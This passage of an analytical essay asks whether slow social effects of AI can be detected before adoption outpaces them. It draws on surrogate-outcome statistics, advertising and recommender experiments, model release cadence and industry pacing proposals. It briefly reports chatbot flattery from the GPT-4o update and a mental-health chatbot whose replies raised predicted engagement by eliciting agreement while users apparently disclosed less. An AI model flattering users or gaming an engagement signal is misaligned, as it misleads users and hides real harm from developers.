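Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills as soon as they expect AI to replace human labor, which would speed up the first step. Total output could grow rapidly throughout, so a government that judged its success by economic growth would see good results while its citizens lost influence, a proxy failure affecting the whole society.

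So far this is almost entirely a prediction. The best-measured part, labour's share of American income, has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century. The timing is also a guess. The process could take decades, or much less if AI keeps improving at its recent pace.

Kulveit and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that new technology has usually made people better off. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into more complex work, where AI may also compete with them. The second is that people would notice the change and stop it. They reply that economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another, so people trying to fix one system would have to use tools that the other systems had already weakened.

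Critics have a stronger case against the step from work to political power. Retired people do little paid work but have a great deal of influence in most democracies because they vote. Norway earns large sums from oil and has remained a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil. Perhaps well-established voting rights and courts can survive even if citizens lose their economic leverage. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that pensioners live among workers on whom the state still depends, so their influence is weak evidence about a country where there is hardly anyone whose work the state needs.

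Another reply is that people could ask AI systems that faithfully serve them to spot the danger and help them resist it. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives a reason why this may not be enough, which is that systems that each do what their users want can still produce a bad result together. If a hundred companies each ask a faithful AI to cut costs, each may sensibly replace its staff, and together they may leave their customers without wages. Governments could respond by taxing the companies and paying everyone an income. The dispute is over whether governments would still have a reason to do so, and no existing society provides a good test.

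Großmann adds that AI may change the values by which people judge it. Someone who has grown up letting AI make most decisions may not see their lack of influence as a loss. People surveyed in 2060 could then report high satisfaction in a society that most people today would reject.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, correction time matters even more than feedback delay. Saxon foresters who learned in the 1920s that their spruce was in trouble still had the land and could plant beech on it. People who discovered they had lost their influence over companies and governments would need that influence to win it back.

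## Can slow effects be predicted from early measurements?

A surrogate outcome is an early measurement that people use to predict a later result. For example, a writing test at age twelve could be a surrogate for writing at eighteen. If the slow effects of AI had good surrogates, people could learn about them in months, and much of the argument from speed would still hold. But foresters' yield tables were also surrogates, and spruce eventually grew more than they predicted.

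### The condition a surrogate has to meet

By the 1980s doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. A trial called CAST gave 755 patients one of two such drugs and 743 a placebo. Researchers stopped it early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die, according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, where a surrogate is a measurement used in place of the outcome, as the extra heartbeats were here. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines the paradox as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

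Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict criterion for avoiding such mistakes. Let *W* be the treatment, *S* the early measurements and *Y* the late result. Then *S* is a surrogate for *Y* if

P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

and *S* carries some information about *Y*. Once we know a patient's early measurements, learning which treatment they had should tell us nothing more about their chances. For this to hold, the treatment must affect the late result only through the early measurements. The heart drugs must have broken this rule, since they improved the heartbeat and still killed people.

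The criterion is hard to meet even in favourable cases. Prentice discusses a plan to judge breast cancer screening by counting advanced cancers instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that other breast cancers hardly ever kill, but narrow enough that once a woman has an advanced cancer, earlier screening makes no difference to her survival.

A surrogate that works for one decision may also fail for another. Smoking habits might be a good surrogate for lung cancer when researchers compare anti-smoking courses, but they would be useless for comparing pills meant to prevent the disease. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about using surrogates at all. He pointed to a large heart disease trial that reduced people's blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected difference in deaths.

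### The surrogate index

A single early measurement rarely captures every way a decision affects a later outcome, so economists have tried combining several. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025), first circulated in 2019, describes a four-step method.

1. Run an experiment that assigns people at random to the new policy or the old one, and record several early outcomes.
2. Find a second group of people whose early and late outcomes are both on record. It doesn't matter if nobody knows which policy they had.
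3. Use the second group to fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early ones. The predicted value is the surrogate index.
4. Apply the formula to everyone in the experiment, and subtract the average for the old policy from the average for the new one.

In the simplest case, the formula gives each early outcome a fixed weight. The predicted late effect is the sum of the policy's effects on the early outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's weight.

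The method requires Prentice's criterion and comparability, the further assumption that early outcomes predict late ones in the same way in both groups. In an example from a World Bank blog post, someone uses Mexican records to predict the late results of a job-training trial in Guatemala.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. In Riverside, 4,405 welfare recipients had been assigned at random to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers tried to predict this figure without the later Riverside results, using a formula fitted to data on 13,725 people in three other places.

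| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme pushed people to take any job quickly, so its effect was large at first and then faded. Someone who assumed that the first eighteen months were typical would have predicted almost twice the true effect, while the surrogate index came within 0.3 points of it.

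This is an impressive result, but six quarters is still a sixth of the nine years the researchers were trying to predict. After three quarters, the index stood at 4.2 points with a standard error of only 0.4, so an analyst who stopped there would have been confident in an estimate that was a third too low. Most of the precision of the six-quarter estimate comes from the assumptions. When Athey and colleagues dropped Prentice's criterion, the same six quarters of data were compatible with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

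They could check their answer only because the nine years had already passed. For new programmes, they suggest building a library of indices that have worked in finished experiments of the same kind. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) gives a commercial example in which a surrogate index's estimates were indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue once the first month of data was available.

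### How a good surrogate can get the sign wrong

Suppose a school's records show that each extra point on a writing test at twelve goes with 0.8 extra points at eighteen. The school earlier introduced small-group lessons, which raised scores by 5 points at twelve and by 4 points at eighteen, as expected from the records. Now it lets pupils draft with a chatbot. Scores at twelve again rise by 5 points, because pupils see many well-made paragraphs. But pupils also get less practice at planning a long piece alone, a skill the short test at twelve doesn't measure, and by eighteen the lost practice lowers their scores by 7 points.

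| | Small-group lessons | Drafting with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on score at 12 | +5 | +5 |
| Predicted effect at 18 | +4 | +4 |
| Effect by other paths | 0 | −7 |
| Actual effect at 18 | +4 | −3 |

The two policies look identical when the pupils are twelve. In general, the late effect is the early effect times its weight, plus any effects on the result through other paths. The prediction has the wrong sign when harm through those other paths outweighs the predicted gain. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) therefore includes, among its conditions for ruling out the paradox, that the treatment does no further harm among people with the same surrogate value. Timber volume was a misleading measure for the spruce growers in this way because it left out the soil.

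The school could add a long essay, written without help, to its tests at twelve. Athey and colleagues also recommend adding measurements for online advertising. Clicks predict sales well when advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Measuring how long people then spend on the seller's website would reveal part of the difference. Adding a measurement only works if someone thinks of what the existing ones miss.

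*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, following the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, lists two more ways a surrogate can mislead. First, the surrogate and the later outcome may share a cause. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) finds that people who phrase their early requests to a chatbot in more varied ways keep using it for longer. Curious people may do both, in which case a company that got everyone to vary their requests would gain nothing. Second, the treatment may improve the surrogate in people whose later outcome doesn't depend on it. If the chatbot raises scores mainly among pupils who would have written well at eighteen anyway, the average at twelve goes up and little changes later.

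### Measuring the delay at Google

People who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them, an effect Google's researchers call ads blindness. A short test of showing more advertisements therefore records the extra clicks but misses most of this learning. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they measured the learning.

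The researchers gave both groups the same advertisements at the end of the test, so any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned earlier. Running an ordinary test for longer wasn't enough, because after three months the test group differs from the control group in both the advertisements it sees and its habits, and a simple comparison mixes the two. The immediate effect of the advertisements also shifts with the seasons and with other changes to the site, by enough to hide the learning.

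This design gave no results until the end, so they added a daily comparison. Each day they showed the new advertisements, for that day only, to a fresh random sample of users who normally saw the old ones. This sample and the long-term test group saw the same advertisements on the same day, so any difference in clicking reflected only the test group's longer exposure.

Across ten changes to the system, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a curve close to

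*L*(1 − e^(−*rt*))

where *t* is the time since the change, *L* is the eventual shift and *r* is a learning rate that all ten changes shared. The quality of the advertisements predicted the shift, so the researchers could build a model that forecast the long-term effect from short-term measurements. In 2011 Google changed how it ranks advertisements to take this effect into account. It later cut the number on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which it says was good for both users and the business.

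Google could predict a slower effect from early measurements, but only after running long experiments to learn how the two were related. Each experiment took about three months and supplied one data point, so even Google had very little data to work with. The model was much less useful for changes to the look of the page. Because the researchers assigned users at random, they couldn't measure how advertisers would react.

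### Recommender systems and chatbots

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Most thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. At Netflix, a review of 200 tests found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months in 95 percent of cases.

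The size of an effect changes over time more often than its direction. On social media, a change in how posts are ranked takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If that effect follows a curve like Google's, a one-week test captures about 15 percent of it and a two-week test about 28 percent.

The exceptions mostly involve the quality of what people see. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off some of the rules that demoted clickbait and similar material. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy, viewing time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months. Flattery from a chatbot may well be another exception, since people tend to like it at first.

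The workshop's reassurance has limits. It treated two months as the long run, which is short for anyone worried about a child's education. Companies usually stop experiments with very large effects early, so the long ones on record are a biased selection, and the participants said that systematic public evidence is scarce. They were also forecasting activity and revenue, which can rise while users become worse off. A surrogate can also fail because people start targeting it. If use on day 7 has predicted use on day 60, a team can raise day-7 use by sending everyone a notification that day, but there is no reason to expect day-60 use to rise as well.

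Chatbot developers often rely on short tests too. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes live tests that compare new versions of a model by measuring user engagement for a week. A week would have been too short in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, where most of the warmer chatbots' advantage disappeared within a month.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot. They trained one model to simulate users and another to predict from a conversation whether the user would come back. They then compared these predictions with the results of 16 live experiments. When both the simulation and the live test showed a significant difference between two versions of Ash, the two agreed on its direction 86 percent of the time.

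The same work shows how such a surrogate can go wrong. In simulations, choosing replies only to get users to agree with Ash achieved 95 percent of the gain in predicted returns achieved with the full set of 26 signals. These replies also drew shorter messages with fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues think happened because users were disclosing less, not feeling better. They added other signals to limit this, and their final version brought more real users back. But patients need relief from their symptoms, which the company can't measure on a large scale because it is hard to get enough people to fill in questionnaires. It has found that people who use Ash more improve more, but something else could cause both.

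A developer who uses simulated users to predict a long-term result is relying on a surrogate for a surrogate. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) points out that the developer must then assume both that simulated behaviour can stand in for people's short-term behaviour and that this short-term behaviour can stand in for the long-term result.

People also change what they ask for as they learn what a model can do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that draft emails. The better model writes routine emails so well that most users go on to ask for help with a difficult one, where any model fails more often. Its overall success rate is therefore 81 percent, against 87 percent for the worse model, although it does at least as well on both kinds of email. Conversely, if people gave up on certain requests because an old model handled them badly,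 a test of a new model may not show its improvement at first.

### Holdout groups, staged release and panels

When no surrogate is good enough, a company can keep some people on the old version and wait. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook keep every new feature from a holdout group to measure the combined effect of many changes. One of Facebook's groups, 0.5 percent of its users, has seen no advertisements since 2013. In 2022 researchers compared how much people in this group and people who saw advertisements as usual valued Facebook, with more than 53,000 participants in all, and found no significant difference.

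In a staged release, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone, and stops if something goes wrong. With 100 million users, a fault that shows up within a two-week first stage reaches 1 million people instead of 100 million. A fault that takes three years to appear will reach all 100 million unless the company waits that long before moving on. If users get the new version in random order, those still waiting also serve as a control group, but only until they get it too.

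A panel follows the same people over time. An average over current users can stay level while every individual gets worse, if new users keep arriving whose skills haven't declined yet. But panels lose people. For example, nearly two thirds of the Character.AI users dropped out within a year. Panels also still need a comparison group. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, use declined steadily in every group. With only one group, the researchers could easily have blamed the decline on a particular feature.

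All three methods weaken once nearly everyone uses AI. A company can withhold its chatbot from a random group, but those people can open a competitor's, so the study then compares two chatbots. The few people who use no chatbot are unusual, perhaps because their parents forbid it, so they make a poor control group.

AI can also affect people who don't use it. Suppose using chatbots directly lowers pupils' writing scores by 6 points. Teachers respond to chatbots by setting fewer essays, which lowers every pupil's score by 4. Users lose 10 points and non-users lose 4, so a study comparing them would find a loss of only 6. Researchers can measure some of the missing effect by assigning whole schools, rather than individual pupils, to use chatbots or not. That wouldn't help with changes in the job market or in university admissions, which reach every school. Facebook's holdout group similarly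 can't show what would happen if nobody saw advertisements.

Finally, the product changes during the study. At the rate OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a pupil who starts at age ten would use about forty versions by eighteen, and a study could measure only the effect of the whole sequence. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for online platforms. They also warn that simple surrogates may do badly when a company launches a new product or radically changes an existing one.

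### Which slow effects can be forecast

A forecast is most trustworthy when the early measurement is close to the late result, researchers have followed many similar changes to their final results, and conditions have stayed much the same. The ratings below are judgements based on these three criteria.

| Effect | Early measurement | Finished cases to learn from | Likely quality of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
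| Whether users keep coming back | Use in the first weeks | Many | Good |
| Experienced workers losing a skill | Work without AI after some months | A few | Fair |
| Pupils' writing at eighteen | Unaided writing at twelve | Only pupils who learned without AI | Doubtful, even in direction |
| Shortage of senior engineers | Hiring of beginners | Past falls in hiring | Fair for supply, poor for demand |
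| People losing influence over institutions | Labour's share of income | None | Poor |

A test of unaided work is a fairly good guide to skill loss because it measures the skill itself, so researchers mainly have to guess whether the loss will grow or level off. It is much harder to predict how much a fall in labour's share of income would matter, because researchers have no completed case to learn from.

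The pupils fall in between. Schools have decades of records linking writing at twelve with writing at eighteen, but those records come from children who had to write their own drafts. The first children who could have used ChatGPT from the age of ten will turn eighteen around 2030. Until then, a poor result at twelve would justify investigating, but a good result would be much weaker evidence that the pupils will write well as adults.

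## Is AI adopted faster than its slow effects can be observed?

Three years, a short time in forestry, may be a long time in AI, depending on how many people start using AI and how many new models developers release while researchers wait for an effect to appear.

### Eighteen models in three years

Suppose that relying on a chatbot has an effect that appears only after three years, and that the developer releases a new model every two months, starting in month 0. The developer will have released eighteen models by month 34, before the effect first appears in month 36.

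The three-year delay is an assumption, but the two-month interval is realistic. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, then GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The average gap between these four releases was 54 days. The table applies a two-month interval to several of the effects discussed above.

| Effect | Time to first sign | Models released by then |
|---|---|---|
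| Flattery, as in the GPT-4o update | 2 days | 1 |
| Attachment to a chatbot | 4 weeks | 1 |
| Possible loss of skill among doctors | 3 months | 2 |
| Assumed slow effect | 3 years | 18 |
| Writing at eighteen, for pupils who start at ten | 8 years | 48 |

The number of users also grows during the wait. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its release on 30 November 2022, 1 billion in August 2026 and 1.2 billion by late September. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, OpenAI Announces* gives intermediate figures of 500 million in March 2025 and almost 700 million a few months later.

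An effect that takes three years of ChatGPT use to appear could not have been observed before 30 November 2025. By then ChatGPT had almost 700 million weekly users, if its audience didn't shrink that autumn, and that was more than half the number it had ten months later. In the example forest, a fault visible at age 60 appeared after foresters had planted 60 percent of the land. Relative to the speed of adoption, a three-year effect of chatbots is therefore about as slow as a sixty-year fault in spruce.

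This comparison is rough. The 1.2 billion is not a final total, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that OpenAI may count someone with several accounts or devices more than once. But The News in Data also reports an outside estimate of about 1.1 billion monthly ChatGPT users for May 2026, so the order of magnitude is probably right.

Early users could serve as a warning for everyone else. By the end of November 2026, people with three years of regular use would make up at most about 8 percent of ChatGPT's weekly audience (100 million out of 1.2 billion), even if none had stopped. Researchers could compare them with newer users, as foresters compared old stands with young ones, and would face the same difficulty. The early users chose to try an unfamiliar product and spent their first year with much weaker models, so they may be a poor guide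 to a child who starts in 2026.

### Tying a harm to a model

Developers can withdraw a model very quickly, as OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o showed. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export-control directive forced it to suspend the model for all users, according to This week in Claude's *Fable 5 launched, then the US government suspended it* (2026). The government wasn't responding to a slow harm. The suspension lasted twenty days, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026).

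Models are retired quickly even without a crisis. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Opus 4.5 for retirement on 22 January 2027, about fourteen months after the November 2025 date in its identifier. GPT-4.5 was available in ChatGPT for sixteen months. If either model caused a harm that took three years to appear, the first sign would come well over a year after the model was withdrawn.

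By then most users would also have used many other models. A developer usually moves its users to a new version at about the same time, so the version and the date change together. If pupils' writing got worse in 2029, researchers would have trouble separating the effects of one model from those of the next, a new exam or a change in how schools teach.

There may also be no faulty version to find, since systems that each do what their users want can still cause harm together. Großmann argues that a harmful outcome isn't enough to show that a system was misaligned, and that judging a system by its consequences leaves open how long to wait before judging. Negligence law avoids this problem by basing fault on what someone could have known when they acted. By that standard, a developer whose system caused harm might not be at fault if the harm showed no sign for three years.

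Fast replacement prevents some slow harms. If a harm needs three years of exposure to a quirk of one model, and nobody uses that model for three years, the harm never happens. The slow harms that remain come from what successive models have in common, such as doing a pupil's exercises for them. Researchers with a suitable comparison group can learn whether such a practice is harmful from pupils who have used eighteen different models, without having to separate the effects of each model.

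### What withdrawing a model leaves behind

Anthropic recommends that people who use Opus 4.5 move to Opus 5.5. Switching would fix a fault that only the old model has, but a pupil who has stopped solving problems alone may not start again with the new one.

Giving up chatbots doesn't restore the practice a pupil has missed. A pupil who skipped ten problems a week for three school years would need three more to catch up at ten extra problems a week. A good tutor, human or AI, might shorten that by choosing the most useful problems. But the pupil would still need months or years to catch up, while the software can be corrected in days.

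Institutions can take even longer to change back. A company that has stopped training beginners can't regain senior staff just by cancelling its AI subscription, and a university that has dropped essay exams needs people who remember how to set and mark them if it wants to bring them back. The more an organisation has built around a model, the more disruptive removing the model becomes. Anthropic gave developers 60 days' notice before retiring Opus 4.5, even though a replacement was ready.

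Developers also can't recall downloaded model weights. Users can copy, change and share them without telling anyone, so developers can't locate every copy the way a forester can locate planted spruce. OpenAI therefore says that developers should consider how malicious users might modify a more capable model when deciding whether to share its weights. Most people will probably stop using an old model once a better one is available, so exposure may fall without a recall. But some people may keep the old model because of the fault that worries others.

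### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it fairly easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know more, so much depends on it that changing it is expensive and slow. One of his examples was leaded petrol, which car makers and oil refiners had built their products around.

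Collingridge advised people to assume they would make mistakes and to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct easily, since he didn't expect better forecasts to solve this problem. Following this advice, a school might keep some classes in which pupils write without AI, a company might continue hiring some beginners, and a developer might run a model on its own computers instead of publishing the weights.

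Keeping the option to reverse AI adoption means giving up some of its possible benefit. If chatbots help pupils learn, a school system that keeps one class in twenty without them loses up to a twentieth of the benefit. But it gets a comparison group and teachers who still know how to teach without chatbots.

Later writers have found gaps in this advice. Audley Genus and Andy Stirling (2018) argued that Collingridge paid too little attention to who takes part in decisions. A reversible planting plan would have helped the German villagers who lost their grazing only if officials had been willing to reverse it for them. Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek (2019) studied online comments about Google Glass, glasses with a camera and a small display. They argued that new technology can change what people mean by privacy, so the values people use to judge a technology may shift while they wait for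 evidence.

Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, argues, much as Collingridge did, that early design choices can entrench behaviour that persists even after the accumulated harm is clear. Drones, for example, can reduce the amount of pesticide that researchers measure on a field. But small farmers mostly can't get them, so the technology favours large farms growing a single crop, a system that relies heavily on pesticides.

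The dilemma applies only partly to AI. Software remains much easier to change than an oil refinery, even when a billion people use it, but the habits and organisations that grow up around the software are harder to change. Late change is still possible, as when governments removed lead from petrol, although that took decades.

### How fast do institutions change?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that there will be more time to learn than the pace of new model releases suggests. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to test a product, retrain staff, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity,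 because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around steam engines.

They also question what early user surveys show. In an August 2024 survey, about 40 percent of American adults said they used generative AI, but this use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If AI enters serious work gradually, its effects on institutions should also build up gradually, and people can correct mistakes along the way.

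User numbers have grown a great deal since then. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026), ChatGPT added 200 million active users in two months. At that rate, it would add another 3.6 billion before a fault that took three years to appear could be seen, so growth will have to slow before then. By Meta's own count, Meta AI reached a billion monthly users in 20 months, helped by being built into apps people already had.

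These figures count someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week the same as a pupil who drafts every essay with one, so they don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Work that has already changed is better evidence against them. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He is describing his own industry, where companies have unusually skilled staff and few regulators to satisfy. A hospital may take much longer to adopt AI.

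Both sides may be right about different effects. Pupils can start using a chatbot without asking their school, so effects on personal skills and habits can spread as fast as the apps do. The loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear requires companies and governments to hand over important decisions to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that kind of change to be slow.

Institutions that are slow to adopt AI may also be slow to correct a mistake. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. Slow adoption protects people only if harm can be detected and corrected before adoption is complete. Suppose schools take ten years to adopt a harmful practice, researchers identify the harm in year six, and schools need another eight years to abandon it. Every school will have adopted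 the practice by year ten, but the schools won't have finished abandoning it until year fourteen.

### Pauses of days and weeks

In 2026, people inside the AI industry began asking for more time. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement that lists 1,386 signatories from leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

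In his second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the main passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No incident had prompted the delay, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

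Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this wait at 60 to 90 days. The aim is to stop AI systems from building better versions of themselves faster than people can follow.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how long these measures would delay AI progress. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days because Anthropic's other research would continue, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait would do more if the company applied it to every new model, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two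 weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A longer wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

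Amodei calls six weeks very substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026) disagrees in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes slowing to 85 when he ought to stop the car.

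The pauses are also short compared with the slow effects discussed here. Six weeks is about 4 percent of three years and 1.4 percent of the eight years between a pupil's tenth and eighteenth birthdays. If a developer on a two-month schedule released its second model six weeks late and then resumed its usual pace, it would still release eighteen models in the first three years, with the last coming out in the middle of month 35 instead of at month 34. The 14-day wait applies to internal research, so it need not delay a public release.

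Anthropic didn't design these measures to reveal slow social effects, so it would be unfair to judge them mainly on that. Two weeks may be enough to find a serious fault in a model before it helps build the next one. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a minimum test period that might start at ten days and rise to ninety, because more capable models have problems that are harder to find in a short test, such as those that appear when they work in large groups or on long tasks.

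Only a much longer slowdown would be comparable to the time the slow effects take to appear. Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement, because they think making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable. He expects great benefits in medicine and other fields, and doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

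A long pause in developing new models would help researchers who study slow effects, because people would be using much the same models throughout. But people could still adopt the existing models. ChatGPT could gain another billion users without any new training, and pupils could keep using it for homework. To limit exposure to a slow harm, schools and other institutions would have to slow their own adoption, which they could do without waiting for AI companies.

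### Could AI make slow effects visible sooner?

AI may be able to speed up some of the measurement. Researchers could use it to mark essays and search school records, or to look for early signs that nobody had thought of. OpenAI says AI-written critiques have already helped people notice flaws in models' answers.

Cheaper marking could help researchers detect a steadily growing harm much sooner. Suppose that drafting with a chatbot lowers pupils' scores on an unaided writing test by one point a year, and that scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Researchers randomly assign pupils to two equal groups and report a harm once the expected difference is twice its standard error.

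| Pupils in each group | Standard error | Difference needed | Time until the harm is that large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 points | 3 points | 3 years |
| 20,000 | 0.15 points | 0.3 points | Under 4 months |

Researchers could find the harm about ten times sooner by testing a hundred times as many pupils. If a new model is released every two months, they would see the first sign after two models instead of eighteen.

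Such a large study has to be very well run. If the automatic marker gave chatbot users an extra 0.3 points for their style, it would exactly hide the harm at four months. Testing more pupils would not reduce that error. The method also assumes that the harm begins at once, so it would miss harm that appears only at eighteen, however many pupils took the test.

AI could also reduce attribution time by checking many possible causes against the data, but it can't supply a comparison group that nobody kept or shorten the eight years before a ten-year-old turns eighteen. The same progress in AI may also speed up the release of new models. If better measurement halved the wait from 36 months to 18, but developers began releasing a model every month, they would still release eighteen models before the first sign of an effect.
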